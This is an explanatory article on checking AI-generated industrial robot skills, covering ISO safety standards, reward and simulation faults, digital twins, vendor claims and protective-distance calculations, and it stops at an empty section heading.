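# Checking industrial robots whose skills were generated by AI

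## What is a generated robot skill, and what has to be checked?

A robot skill is a reusable unit of robot behaviour, such as picking a metal part out of a tray. It can be a program, a trained neural network, or a mixture of the two. For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers wrote skills by hand. A generated skill is one whose program, training objective or training data came mainly from an AI system. It can run on the arm, controller and gripper the factory already owns, but its origin affects how much anyone knows about the robot's behaviour before the arm moves.

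An industrial robot has no particular job when it leaves its maker. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines it in a draft vocabulary as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three programmable axes, and does not specify its purpose. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for the robot itself, classifies the robot as partly completed machinery (ISO, 2025). A companion standard, ISO 10218-2, covers the finished installation, which includes the workpieces and the task program (ISO, 2025). A new program therefore changes the installation that has to be checked, even if the hardware stays the same.

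### A running example

In a small fictional factory cell with ordinary equipment, a robot arm takes metal parts one at a time from a tray, sets each in a clamping fixture, and lets go once the clamp has closed. Every few minutes a worker walks up and refills the tray while the arm keeps working.

The clamp could close on the worker's finger, the arm could press a hand against the fixture, or the gripper could drop a part. Each of these is a hazard, which a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard, defines as a potential source of harm (ISO, 2025). Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The clamp is always a hazard, but its risk depends on how often fingers come near it and how badly it would injure them. Moving the tray two metres from the fixture would reduce the risk without changing the hazard. The object in the gripper also matters. ISO 10218-2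 illustrates this by contrasting a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues.

The fixture needs particular attention because it can trap a hand against the gripper. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety agency's technical manual, distinguishes transient contact, where the struck body part is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, where a fixed object (here, the fixture) holds it in place. For installations that permit contact, US guidance gives force and pressure limits for each combination of contact type and body region.

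### How engineers prepare such a cell

The integrator is the company that combines the robot, tools and guards into a working installation. Sometimes the robot's maker or the factory takes this role.

Traditionally, a programmer uses a teach pendant, a handheld control box, to steer the arm to a point above the tray and store that position, then lowers the arm and stores the next, and so on to the fixture and back. During teaching, the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the programmer holds a three-position switch in its middle setting. Releasing the switch or squeezing it harder stops the arm. OSHA (1987) described the resulting steps as "up-down, left-right, in-out". Engineers can also write the program on a separate computer and load it later. For the example cell, the finished program might have twenty lines: move above the next slot, descend, close the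 gripper, lift, travel to the fixture, wait for the clamp signal, open, retreat.

The integrator also assesses the risks. OSHA describes a process in which a team lists the tasks people do around the robot, identifies the hazards of each task, estimates the risks and chooses a measure against each one. The team should include the affected workers, and the list should cover tasks outside normal production, such as clearing jams or changing the lamp above the arm. The US robot standard calls for a documented assessment before commissioning. OSHA recommends a separate assessment for each cell, even when two look identical, because they may handle different parts or only one may be beside a walkway.

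Fences, interlocked gates and light curtains deal with much of the risk by keeping people and moving machinery apart. In the example, the worker has to reach the tray, so the integrator adds a laser scanner that covers the floor in front of it. When the worker steps into that area, the arm comes to a monitored standstill, in which its motors stay powered and the control system checks that it holds its position. A protective function like this, whose failure would raise the risk of injury, is called a safety function.

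Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its performance level, or PL, from a (lowest) to e (highest). According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, earlier robot standards required level d across the board. In Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, level d corresponds to a probability of dangerous failure of at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the example, a dangerous failure would be a fault that leaves the arm moving after the worker has stepped in. At one such failure per million hours, a cell that ran day and night would average one in about 114 years. According to DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, the grade depends on the structure of the control system (including redundancy and testing), the failure rates of its components, the effectiveness of fault detection, and the rate of failures with a common cause.

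Before the cell starts production, the integrator runs a site acceptance test and the factory verifies the result. The test confirms that the equipment performs as expected with the site's own power, machines and surroundings. In later inspections, inspectors check for drift. They can do this quickly by comparing the checksum of the safety settings, a short number computed from them, with the one on file. A mismatch means that the settings have changed.

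### Why a fixed program makes this manageable

All of this work relies on the robot's movement being predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant, a condition OSHA states explicitly. An engineer can read the twenty lines, find the point where the gripper comes nearest to the tray, and measure the force there. The measurement remains valid because the arm will pass through the same point tomorrow. If somebody edits the program, comparing the old and new versions shows which line changed.

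The condition has limits even for hand-written programs. OSHA warns that complex programs contain moves so rare that they surprise people, and that a change in the part or the surroundings can alter the robot's movements. It also cites studies in Sweden and Japan that found many accidents happened during programming, testing and repair rather than normal operation. A fixed program therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but it gives assessors a short list of motions to examine and a reason to believe the list is complete.

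### What changes when an AI system produces the skill

As Burn, Short and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative and Industrial Robotics* (2026), conventional robot installations are reliable, but they need extensive programming for each task and cope badly with variation in the product. Generating skills is commercially attractive because a factory that could afford one carefully taught program for its best-selling part can now request a skill for every part in its catalogue.

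The supply of skills grows faster than the supply of evidence about them, which is the central argument of *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for physical machines. One of its cases is Eurekaverse, which generates simulated terrain for training robots. A full run costs about 15 US dollars in language-model fees but occupies eight graphics processors for about 24 hours, because the system has to train policies on the terrain to evaluate it. Physical trials take up the robot and often a person to supervise it. If an AI system delivers thirty loading skills in an afternoon, a risk assessment team used to one new program a month will struggle to keep up, however good the skills are.

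Some generated skills are also unreadable. An AI system may produce an ordinary program, which an engineer can open and correct, or it may help to produce a policy, which is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into robot actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction ("put the next part in the fixture") directly to actions. Its behaviour depends on learned numerical weights, with no line that sets how close the gripper may come to the tray. The robot's path can also vary between runs, because a glossy part or the worker's sleeve at the edge of the camera image can change the motion. Policies are meant to vary their actions in response to sensor readings, but OSHA's condition rules out that variation.

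Burn and colleagues judge that such large models are still hard to validate for direct control of safety-critical motion. They would use the models mainly for planning and leave the movements to conventional controllers. That division is sensible, but their architecture is a concept they have not yet tested as a whole. Readable code also helps only so far. A generated program may be clear but call a learned policy for the grasp, and the policy can't be read the way code can. Even a fully readable program offers no protection if nobody has time to read it.

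Li and colleagues observe that a software project usually comes with a suite of tests that a programmer can run after every change. A robot skill comes with none, so somebody has to build them. One common tool is a digital twin, a computer model of a particular robot, its workplace and the objects in it. With a twin of the example cell, engineers can check that the gripper fits between the clamp's jaws and that the arm clears the fixture before the real robot moves. But AI systems now build simulated worlds too, and the model that wrote a program often writes the checks on it as well.

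The same error can then enter both the skill and its test. Suppose the AI system misreads a drawing and takes the parts to be 40 millimetres tall when they are 50. It uses the wrong height in both the skill and the twin. Every simulated load succeeds, but on the factory floor the gripper comes down too far and hits the first real part. A twin from an independent team might also contain mistakes, but probably not that one. Engineers call the difference between a skill's behaviour in simulation and on the physical robot the sim-to-real gap. It exists even without such errors, for example because real parts are oily and slip.

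### Task, harm and evidence

Whoever approves the cell needs to determine separately whether the skill loads the parts, whether it avoids hurting the worker, and whether the evidence on file supports either conclusion.

A specification states what a skill must or must not do, precisely enough that the skill can be checked against it. An example is "the gripper opens only after the clamp sensor reports that the clamp has closed". Verification is checking that the skill meets the specification. Validation is checking that the skill and the specification itself are right for the real use. A skill can pass verification and still be unfit for its use. If a metal shaving keeps the clamp's jaws from gripping the part but the sensor still reports that the clamp has closed, the skill meets the specification and leaves the part loose in the fixture, a fault that only validation might expose.

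Mismatches like this occur in research. Li and colleagues report that the developers of OpenRUA, which runs general-purpose coding agents on simulated robots, analyzed failed trials. About a quarter of the failures involved a success condition that the instruction left out or a test rule that contradicted the instruction.

Task success and safety are likewise different properties. A skill can load every part and still swing the arm past a worker's head. OSHA's manual describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, the robot resumed its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker. A check of task success alone would have found nothing wrong. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding, servicing during automatic operation, and failure to consider locking out the power as possible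 causes.

The two aims can conflict. An agent that retries after each failed grasp will load more parts, but the paper on FAEA, another coding-agent system for robots, warns that persistent retrying can be hazardous near people. In the example cell, each retry sends the arm back to the tray the worker is filling.

Even a reliable skill also fails far more often than a safety function is allowed to. Suppose the arm loads 120 parts an hour and the skill succeeds 99 percent of the time, which would be excellent by research standards. It still fails more than once an hour. Most of those failures would only waste a part, but the rate is far too high for the skill to be relied on to protect the worker, since a safety function at performance level d (PL d) has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. The integrator therefore uses the scanner and the monitored standstill to protect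 the worker, though they don't help get parts into the fixture.

Every trial needs a judge to decide whether it succeeded. The judge can be a rule in the simulator, an AI model, a person, or a physical measurement, and it can be wrong. On FailBench, a test of automatic failure detectors cited by Li and colleagues, the best of thirteen detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real successes and the share of real failures that a detector labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. If the best detector erred equally in both directions, it would label 23 of every 100 failed loads as successes.

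Even a correct judgment covers only what was judged. ViLaIn, a system that turns instructions into formal planning problems, produces correct syntax at least 99 percent of the time, but in its hardest domain only 58 percent of its problems lead to a plan that an automatic validator accepts. The validator checks the plan before any robot moves. Similarly, if the digital twin for the loading skill contains an arm, a tray and a fixture but no worker, ten thousand successful simulated runs are evidence about loading parts but not about whether the worker's hand is safe.

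## How do AI systems produce a robot's skills and its digital twin?

An AI system can write the robot's program, write the objective and code used to train a policy, or generate the examples that train a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Each method usually involves a simulator, and AI systems increasingly build the simulated workplace too. The method determines what an engineer can inspect afterwards.

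### Writing the robot's program

Early systems used a language model to choose among ready-made skills. In SayCan (2022), according to a survey by Li and colleagues, the model scored a written description of each skill, the system weighted each score by a learned estimate of that skill's chance of success, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest weighted score. Code as Policies (2023) instead gave the model a few examples and had it write Python code that called perception functions to locate objects, did geometric arithmetic on the results and called control functions to move the arm. Because the program remains after the run, an engineer can rerun it from another starting position, compare it with an earlier version and correct the part that fails.

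A generated program for the loading cell might call one function to find the next part in the tray, add a clearance to the part's height, and call others to lower and close the gripper. The program can use only the functions that developers have provided. If none of them reads the force at the gripper's fingers, the program cannot directly detect a slipping part, even if a highly capable model wrote it.

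Recent systems also have the model debug its own program. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project of Nvidia and four US universities, gave a commercial coding agent a simulated robot and a detailed record of each run. For every call to a perception, planning or control function, the record includes the inputs, the returned value and, where useful, camera images from just before and after. In one task, the robot had to drive to a table and pick up a radio, but it never reached the radio. The record showed that the robot had detected the radio but that the navigation planner kept returning errors, because the program had chosen stopping points within about 20 centimetres of the table edge, where the collision avoidance rules did not allow the robot to stand. The agent left the perception and grasping code unchanged and added a routine that tries several directions of approach. The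 robot then picked up the radio.

ASPIRE keeps repairs like this one in a library of notes for later tasks. Each note describes the failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. Before a note enters the library, a separate agent has to reproduce the repair's success on the original task. Nobody rechecks the note after that, and Lu and colleagues warn that old notes can become misleading.

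An agent that only repairs its own work can get stuck patching a strategy that will never succeed. ASPIRE therefore adds an evolutionary search. In each round, the agent writes several different programs, runs them all, and bases the next round on the best ones and their remaining failures.

Lu and colleagues measured what these components contribute on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with shifted objects or altered instructions. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding agent, the basic system succeeded 14 percent of the time on average. Adding the execution engine, which gives the agent a detailed record of where its program failed and reruns repaired programs, raised that to 62 percent. Adding evolutionary search raised it to 72 percent. The agent practised on 15 layouts of each task and the researchers scored the finished program on 50 others, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising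 object positions. All the layouts came from the same simulator, though.

Newer models score close to the maximum on this benchmark. With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averages 99 percent across 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks. On one group of ten tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 98.8 percent at an estimated cost of 12 US dollars per task.

The stronger models sometimes succeed in ways that an engineer might not expect. In one task, the robot has to push a plate to the front of a stove, and the altered layout puts a bowl and a box in the way. Opus 5.5's program shoved both aside and then pushed the plate, succeeding in 84 percent of trials. The program by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lifted the plate over the clutter instead, succeeding in 62 percent. Either approach is reasonable on a simulated table, but in the loading cell, a program that clears its path by pushing could push the worker's hand.

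Lu and colleagues also gave three notes from simulation to a coding agent working on a physical two-armed robot of a different type. The notes raised success at lifting a soda can from 13 of 20 trials to 19, and at operating a drawer from none to 11. Placing a bowl on a plate worked in all 20 trials with or without the notes. The agent still had to write and debug a new program on the physical robot, so the trials tested whether the notes helped, not whether programs written in simulation would run unchanged.

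### Writing the objective that a policy learns from

Some movements, such as wriggling a part into a tight fixture, are hard to write as a list of steps, so engineers often train a policy for them by reinforcement learning. At each time step, the policy receives a description of the situation and outputs an action, and a formula called the reward scores the result. Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the total reward. A termination rule ends each attempt, for example when the part falls. The situation descriptions, actions, reward, termination rule and simulated physics together form a Markov decision process (MDP).

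Rewards are easy to get wrong. Suppose a reward for the loading task gives 1 point for every time step the part spends within 5 millimetres of its seat, and a 10-point bonus for letting go, which ends the attempt. If an attempt lasts up to 200 steps, training will favour a policy that never lets go, because it can score nearly 200 points, while one that seats the part and releases it at once scores about 11.

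Eureka (2023) had a language model write this formula. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, Eureka established the basic loop of writing reward code and revising it using feedback from training. The loop takes a lot of computation because testing each candidate reward requires training a policy in full.

Writing the reward is only part of setting up a task for a robot to learn. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *HARBOR*, note that specialists often spend days to weeks setting up a single new task. Their system assigns the stages to separate AI agents: installing the simulator, building the task, writing the reward, connecting the training code, varying the simulated physics and tuning the training. After each stage, an automatic check called a gate determines whether the work can proceed. For instance, one gate tests the code that moves the arm by sending random commands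 and comparing the position the arm reaches with the one commanded, which can expose errors in the controller or the geometry.

The HARBOR team compared their system with Eureka on four simulated tasks, using the same language model and time budget. Both did well at lifting a box and grasping with a robotic hand. Eureka's policies never succeeded at stacking cubes or putting an object into a drawer, while HARBOR's succeeded in 89 and 94 percent of trials respectively. The researchers attribute the drawer result to feedback about the robot's behaviour, which HARBOR used to detect that the object was hitting the drawer. They attribute the cube result to advice that people had written into the system beforehand, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agents worked out unaided.

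When the researchers removed the gates in a separate test on a simpler pushing task, a defect in the code that renders the simulated images went unnoticed, and reward writing succeeded in 6 of 10 runs instead of 9. Li, Jin and colleagues say their gates catch common engineering errors but do not guarantee that the final policy does the right thing.

A robot can learn nothing useful from a training environment that runs without errors. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called ARPG. Its agents write the components of the MDP in a fixed order: task parameters, objective, variables, constraints, then states, actions and rewards. Each component depends on the earlier ones. For example, a reward that uses a workpiece's height makes sense only if that height is among the variables. When an agent reports low confidence in its component,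 an error-correction agent reviews it against a checklist, and the original agent revises it.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted how many of ten generated environments ran without error and how many led to a policy that met the task's success criteria.

| Simulated task | Claude Code: environments that ran | Claude Code: successful policies | ARPG: environments that ran | ARPG: successful policies |
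|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Humanoid walking | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lifting an object | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

A current agent might do better, since Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a leading model and ten runs per task leave wide margins of error. But an engineer who checked only for error messages would have accepted 27 of Claude Code's 30 environments, none of which yielded a usable policy.

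Je-Gal and colleagues inspected some of the failures by hand. One humanoid reward multiplied forward speed by a score for upright posture and another for heading. An early policy that scores 0.3 on both receives only 9 percent of the reward for moving forward, while large penalties for instability still apply, so the reward does little to encourage walking. In several of the lifting tasks, the policy got no reward for raising the object until a strict test detected a grasp. Other environments ended an attempt when the object fell below a certain height but didn't specify whether that height was measured from the floor or the table.

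More than half of ARPG's humanoid and lifting runs failed to produce a successful policy, and the researchers trace many of the remaining failures to badly balanced reward weights and mismatched coordinate systems. They tested only tasks in which the simulator supplies the state directly, with no camera. In the loading cell, a policy would first have to find the part in an image.

Training can also take place on physical robots. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes coding agents that improve policies on real hardware for tasks such as inserting a pin. People first help the agents build an automatic reset, a check on each attempt and limits for safe operation. The agents then run their experiments with these in place. If the check accepts a half-inserted pin, every later improvement will be based on that error.

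### Training a VLA on examples

A VLA learns mainly by imitation. Each training example pairs camera images and an instruction with the action that followed, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar actions in similar situations. A person can supply the examples by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). In the loading cell, an operator might load several hundred parts this way while the computer records the images and the arm's movements.

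Companies are also collecting data from ordinary work. According to Big Technology's *Rivian CEO*, workers in Rivian's car plants wear cameras that record their movements for Mind Robotics, and other cameras in the plants film them from the outside. Mind Robotics is developing factory robots with a model based on the transformer, the type of network behind language models. Such video is plentiful and shows where a hand goes, but it can't directly measure how hard the hand grips.

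AI systems can also supply training examples. Li and colleagues report that validated robot programs can generate successful runs for training a policy. A program like ASPIRE's could load parts in a simulator thousands of times, and a VLA could then learn from the recordings. A mistake in the program, or in the check that selected the successful runs, would pass into the VLA's weights, where nobody can find it by reading them. A VLA trained only on human demonstrations isn't strictly a generated skill, but it is just as hard to inspect.

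A VLA's training examples also limit what it can handle. Lu and colleagues found that π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, largely failed on LIBERO-PRO when the task was paraphrased. Comparing this result with ASPIRE's needs some care because ASPIRE's agent had practised on 15 layouts of each altered task. In a factory, a policy trained on "put the next part in the fixture" may fail when someone types "load the clamp".

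### Building the digital twin

The simulator needs a description of the robot, the workplace and the objects. The robot usually comes with its own description. In ARPG, for example, a file lists the arm's links, joints, motors and physical limits. For the other objects, an AI system can get the shapes, positions and physical properties from existing design files, generate them from a written description, or reconstruct them from images.

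NVIDIA's NuRec software turns real sensor data into scenes for the company's robot simulator, Isaac Sim. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a great many soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until pictures rendered from them match the recorded images. The result can look almost like a photograph. But to simulate the gripper touching anything, Isaac Sim also needs solid surfaces, separate objects and values for their physical properties, and only part of this can be derived from appearance.

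Cameras capture geometry best, but with some gaps. They can't see the underside of the fixture, and many reconstruction methods handle shiny metal poorly because its appearance changes with the viewing angle. Images from a single moving camera also don't determine the size of the scene, because a cell twice as large, filmed from twice as far away, gives the same pictures. The software therefore needs at least one known length.

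A video of the clamp opening and closing shows the axis its jaw turns on and how far the jaw moved during the recording. It doesn't show the closing force or the looseness in the joint, both of which affect whether the clamp holds a part.

An image doesn't show a part's mass. A painted steel part can look the same as a painted aluminium part of the same size but weigh nearly three times as much. Motion doesn't necessarily reveal mass either, because a part sliding to rest on a level table slows at a rate of μ*g* whatever its mass, where μ is the coefficient of friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A video of a sliding part can therefore yield an estimate of friction, but a scan of parts lying still in a tray yields neither friction nor mass.

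If the AI system gets friction wrong, a grasp can succeed in simulation and fail on the real robot. Suppose two fingers hold a half-kilogram part, which weighs 4.9 newtons, by pressing on it with 15 newtons each. Friction can support up to 2 × μ × 15 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the AI system assumes that μ is 0.5, the simulated grip can support 15 newtons and the part stays put. If the real part is oily and μ is 0.1, the real grip can support only 3 newtons and the part slips out.

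The twin also needs sensor models, which predict the robot's sensor readings. A realistic model of the loading cell's camera would include delay, noise and glare, and a model of the clamp sensor would include the jaw position at which its signal switches. A scan of the cell doesn't capture these properties, so engineers need data sheets or measurements of the sensors.

HARBOR uses one method of estimating values that images don't supply. A user provides recordings of the real robot's movements, and the system searches for the simulator settings that best reproduce them. But a good match doesn't always identify each value. For example, the force needed to push a part steadily across a level table is μ*mg*, so a recording of that force fixes only the product of the friction coefficient μ and the mass *m*. A twin with half the mass and twice the friction would fit equally well, but it would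 underestimate the force needed to lift the part.

Because some uncertainty always remains, HARBOR also varies properties such as object mass during training, so that the policy learns to handle a range of values. This helps if the real value lies within the range, but an AI system that has misjudged the part may also misjudge the range. In one of HARBOR's four simulators, the agents struggled to find physical settings that gave stable control, and the policy for grasping with a robotic hand never succeeded.

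### GRID, a commercial system

In September 2026 General Robotics, a company in Redmond, Washington, whose founders came from Microsoft, announced that its GRID platform now automates the whole sequence. *GRID* (Vemprala, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described an early version aimed mostly at drones. In that version, one language model proposed a plan, another criticised it, and the first then wrote code and corrected it using results from simulation.

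General Robotics (2026) describes a much longer loop for the current system. GRID determines which skills a task requires and selects a combination of AI models and conventional methods. It builds and runs the simulations needed to train, test and refine the skills, then manages their deployment on the robot. It monitors the robot's performance and failures, decides what to change, and repeats the process. Linked databases called knowledge graphs store lessons from each robot, task and failure for use in later projects.

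Jungco (2026), in *NVIDIA-Backed GRID*, relays a company example in which GRID reproduced a movement from a short video clip in a simulator, then generated its own training data to teach a robot the skill. General Robotics also tested the system on progressively harder versions of a laboratory task, pouring from a test tube into a beaker.

The company says that setting up a new robot now takes as little as two hours instead of a month, importing an AI model as little as 20 minutes instead of three days, and transferring a skill to a different type of robot as little as an hour and a half instead of three days. It also says that creating and deploying a new skill takes as little as two days, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

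"As little as" describes the best case, and press reports have sometimes dropped that qualification. SiliconANGLE's *General Robotics’ GRID platform engineers itself, cutting robot setup to hours* (2026) gave an hour and a half as the maximum time for transferring a skill. John Koetsier's *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code* relays savings of 99.7 percent for robot set-up and nearly 98 percent for skill transfer. Those percentages match a calculation that counts all 24 hours of each day the work previously took. Measured against three eight-hour working days, the saving on skill transfer would still be about 94 percent.

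General Robotics has roughly a dozen customers in manufacturing, logistics, energy and defence, and revenue in the millions of dollars, according to GeekWire, which interviewed its chief executive, Ashish Kapoor. One customer is HTX, a government agency in Singapore that handles science and technology for the home affairs ministry. By Kapoor's account, the two have been working together for about a year and a half. General Robotics says its unnamed customers include "global top 5" companies in car manufacturing and port operations. It is an authorised integrator for the robot maker Fanuc and also works with Galaxea, which makes mobile two-armed robots.

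As Jungco points out, the times come from the company, and no independent party has benchmarked them. The announcement also omits success rates, trial counts, injury data and who approves a skill before it reaches a customer's robot. Two days from request to deployment could include thorough testing or very little. GRID's customers and investors, who include Nvidia, are evidence of commercial interest, but they don't establish how well the generated skills work.

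### ABB's simulation tools

Established robot makers are adding similar functions to their engineering software. ABB (2026) announced in March that it was integrating Nvidia's Omniverse simulation libraries into RobotStudio, its software for planning and programming robot cells. The product page for the new version, RobotStudio HyperReality, lists photorealistic simulation, synthetic training data, model training and virtual commissioning that includes perception. In virtual commissioning, engineers run the cell's control software against a simulated cell before they build the real one.

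ABB has an advantage in modelling the arm itself. Its simulated controller runs the same firmware as the physical one, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *ABB, NVIDIA Partner to Deliver Industrial-Grade Physical AI at Scale*, so the simulated arm should respond to a command much as the real arm does. The surroundings are harder to model. ABB's robotics president, Marc Segura, gives the example of vibration from a nearby stamping press disturbing a robot's work, according to the Bulgarian news outlet Banker. Banker also reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn is testing the software on installing small side buttons, a task in which shadows often interfere with the robot's vision.

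Segura claimed that the partners had removed the last barriers to industrial physical AI "by closing the sim-to-real gap". NVIDIA put the accuracy at 99 percent and projected that deployment costs would fall by up to 40 percent. These are the vendors' own figures, published while customers were still piloting the product. The 99 percent could refer to the arm's position, the rendered images or the contact forces, and the simulation would show the oily part slipping only if the contact forces were accurate.

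### How the faults would appear in the loading cell

Each method produces different files, and a fault in one file can go unnoticed while the others look correct. The examples below are invented, but several follow patterns from the studies above.

| Generated artefact | Typical fault | Appearance in the loading cell |
|---|---|---|
| Robot program | It treats a height above the bench as a height above the robot's base | The gripper closes on air or drives into the tray |
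| Note from an earlier task | The advice no longer fits, a risk Lu and colleagues describe | A note recommends approaching from another side, and the arm swings through the space where the worker stands |
| Reward | It pays more for holding the part than for releasing it | The arm carries the part to the fixture and never lets go |
| Termination rule | It gives a height with no reference point, as in cases Je-Gal and colleagues found | Dropped parts land on the bench, above the limit, and training continues as if nothing had happened |
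| Training examples | They show only full trays | The policy fumbles the last few parts before each refill |
| Scene geometry | The reconstruction omits a surface hidden from the camera | The real arm strikes a bracket behind the fixture |
| Joint model | The simulated clamp closes faster than the real one | A policy that learned to release after a fixed delay drops the part before the jaws meet |
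| Mass and friction | The AI system assumes a dry part | An oily part slips from a grip that held it in simulation |
| Sensor model | The simulated camera has no glare | A reflection shifts the estimated position of the part, and the gripper misses |
| Success check | It tests only the final position of the part | A run passes although the arm shoved the tray aside on the way |

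## How is safe behaviour written down so that it can be checked?

A checker needs a specification to recognise any of the faults in the table above, and "load the parts safely" is too vague to serve as one. A usable specification refers to measurable quantities, such as the distance to the worker, the speed of the arm and the signal from the clamp, and sets a time by which each must change.

### Where the requirements come from

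Some requirements come from the task. For example, the part's drawing and the next machining step determine how precisely the part has to sit in the fixture. Other requirements come from the equipment, such as the arm's payload, the range and top speed of each joint, and the grip force that would dent a part.

The remaining rules come from the risk assessment. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that ISO 10218-2 now leaves the method of assessment to ISO 12100 but lists far more for the integrator to consider. The list of tasks grew from 10 to 22 and now includes commissioning, changes to the application and software integration. Each combination of a task and a hazard can lead to a rule. For example, the arm could trap the worker's hand during a tray refill, so it has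 to be still when the worker is close. When a technician clears a jam, the clamp has to stay open whatever the arm is doing, because it could close on the technician's fingers.

The real robot also has to be able to measure every quantity used in the rule. Li and colleagues point out that a success rule in a simulator can use quantities that the robot cannot observe. A simulator stores the exact position of every part, whereas the loading cell has only a camera and a clamp sensor. An engineer could therefore check a rule about exact positions in the digital twin but not on the factory floor.

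### Always, eventually, until

Engineers can write rules about order and timing in temporal logic. A common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a run of the robot as a sequence of steps. At each step, basic statements such as "the clamp is closed" are true or false. A few operators relate one step to others. G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". An arrow means "if … then".

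| Plain sentence | In LTL |
|---|---|
| Whenever the gripper holds a part, it keeps hold until the clamp has closed | G(holding → (holding U clamp closed)) |
| Every part that the arm picks up eventually sits in the fixture | G(picked up → F seated) |
| Whenever the robot observes a person, it stops at the next step | G(person observed → X stop) |

The last rule comes from *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks AI-written skills for a wheeled robot and a quadcopter. The rule's meaning depends on the length of a step, which in VASO is a single command or a move to a new waypoint. An arm travelling at a metre a second couldn't stop in time to comply if a step lasted 10 milliseconds, but if a step lasted five seconds, the arm could hit the worker and still comply. The second rule in the table has no deadline, so an arm satisfies it however late it seats the part.

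Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and deadlines. Its basic statements compare a signal with a number, as in "the arm's speed is at most 0.01 metres a second", and its operators can include a time window, as in "eventually within 0.4 seconds". Engineers need to justify the numbers, and they can do this by calculation for the distance between the worker and the arm.

### Deriving a protective distance

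Under a method called speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops early enough that a person cannot reach it while it is still moving. The person must therefore be at least this far away when the system begins to react:

protective distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

Suppose the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards the worker at 1.0 metres a second. The scanner and controller need 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to brake.

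| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The worker walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| The arm keeps moving while the system reacts | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| The arm brakes steadily to rest | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | chosen for this example | 0.15 m |
| Protective distance | | 1.04 m |

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to an unfenced robot that solders cables onto electric motors. The allowances are a safety margin for intrusion, the uncertainty in the robot's position, and the uncertainty in the position of whatever the sensor detects.

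Kim and colleagues took the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the specification's distance formulas moved into Annex L of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. ISO marks that annex as normative, so an integrator who claims to follow the standard has to apply it.

The walking speed also comes from a standard. ISO 13855, which covers where to place light curtains and similar detectors, sets the approach speed at 1.6 metres a second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). Using the higher speed for the worker at the tray would lengthen the distance to 1.20 metres.

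A new skill can change the protective distance even when the hardware stays the same. If a generated program moves the arm at 1.5 metres a second instead of 1.0, with the same braking force and load, stopping takes 0.45 seconds and the protective distance rises to 1.52 metres. Slowing the arm to 0.25 metres a second would reduce the distance to 0.46 metres. A walking humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the longest stopping time measured.

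Wear and poor visibility can also increase the distance a robot must keep from people. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared and the allowance for sensing grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, with weaker braking accounting for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person standing 2.0 metres from the robot, who was far enough away before these changes, would now be 0.86 metres too close. The calculation should therefore use the slowest reaction and weakest braking that engineers have validated, because average values would make the required distance too short.

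Cautious rules slow production, however. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm repeating a pick-and-place path near a moving person for 15,000 seconds. Under the classical rule, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at 1.6 metres a second, the arm completed 41 laps. Under a rule that accounted for the person's acceleration and let the arm swerve, it completed 994 but strayed far from its path. Kim and colleagues found a smaller slowdown when they replayed recordings from their factory. Stopping whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the worktable added 23 percent to production time, while recalculating the protective distance ten times a second for each part of the arm added 11 percent.

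### Scoring a recorded run

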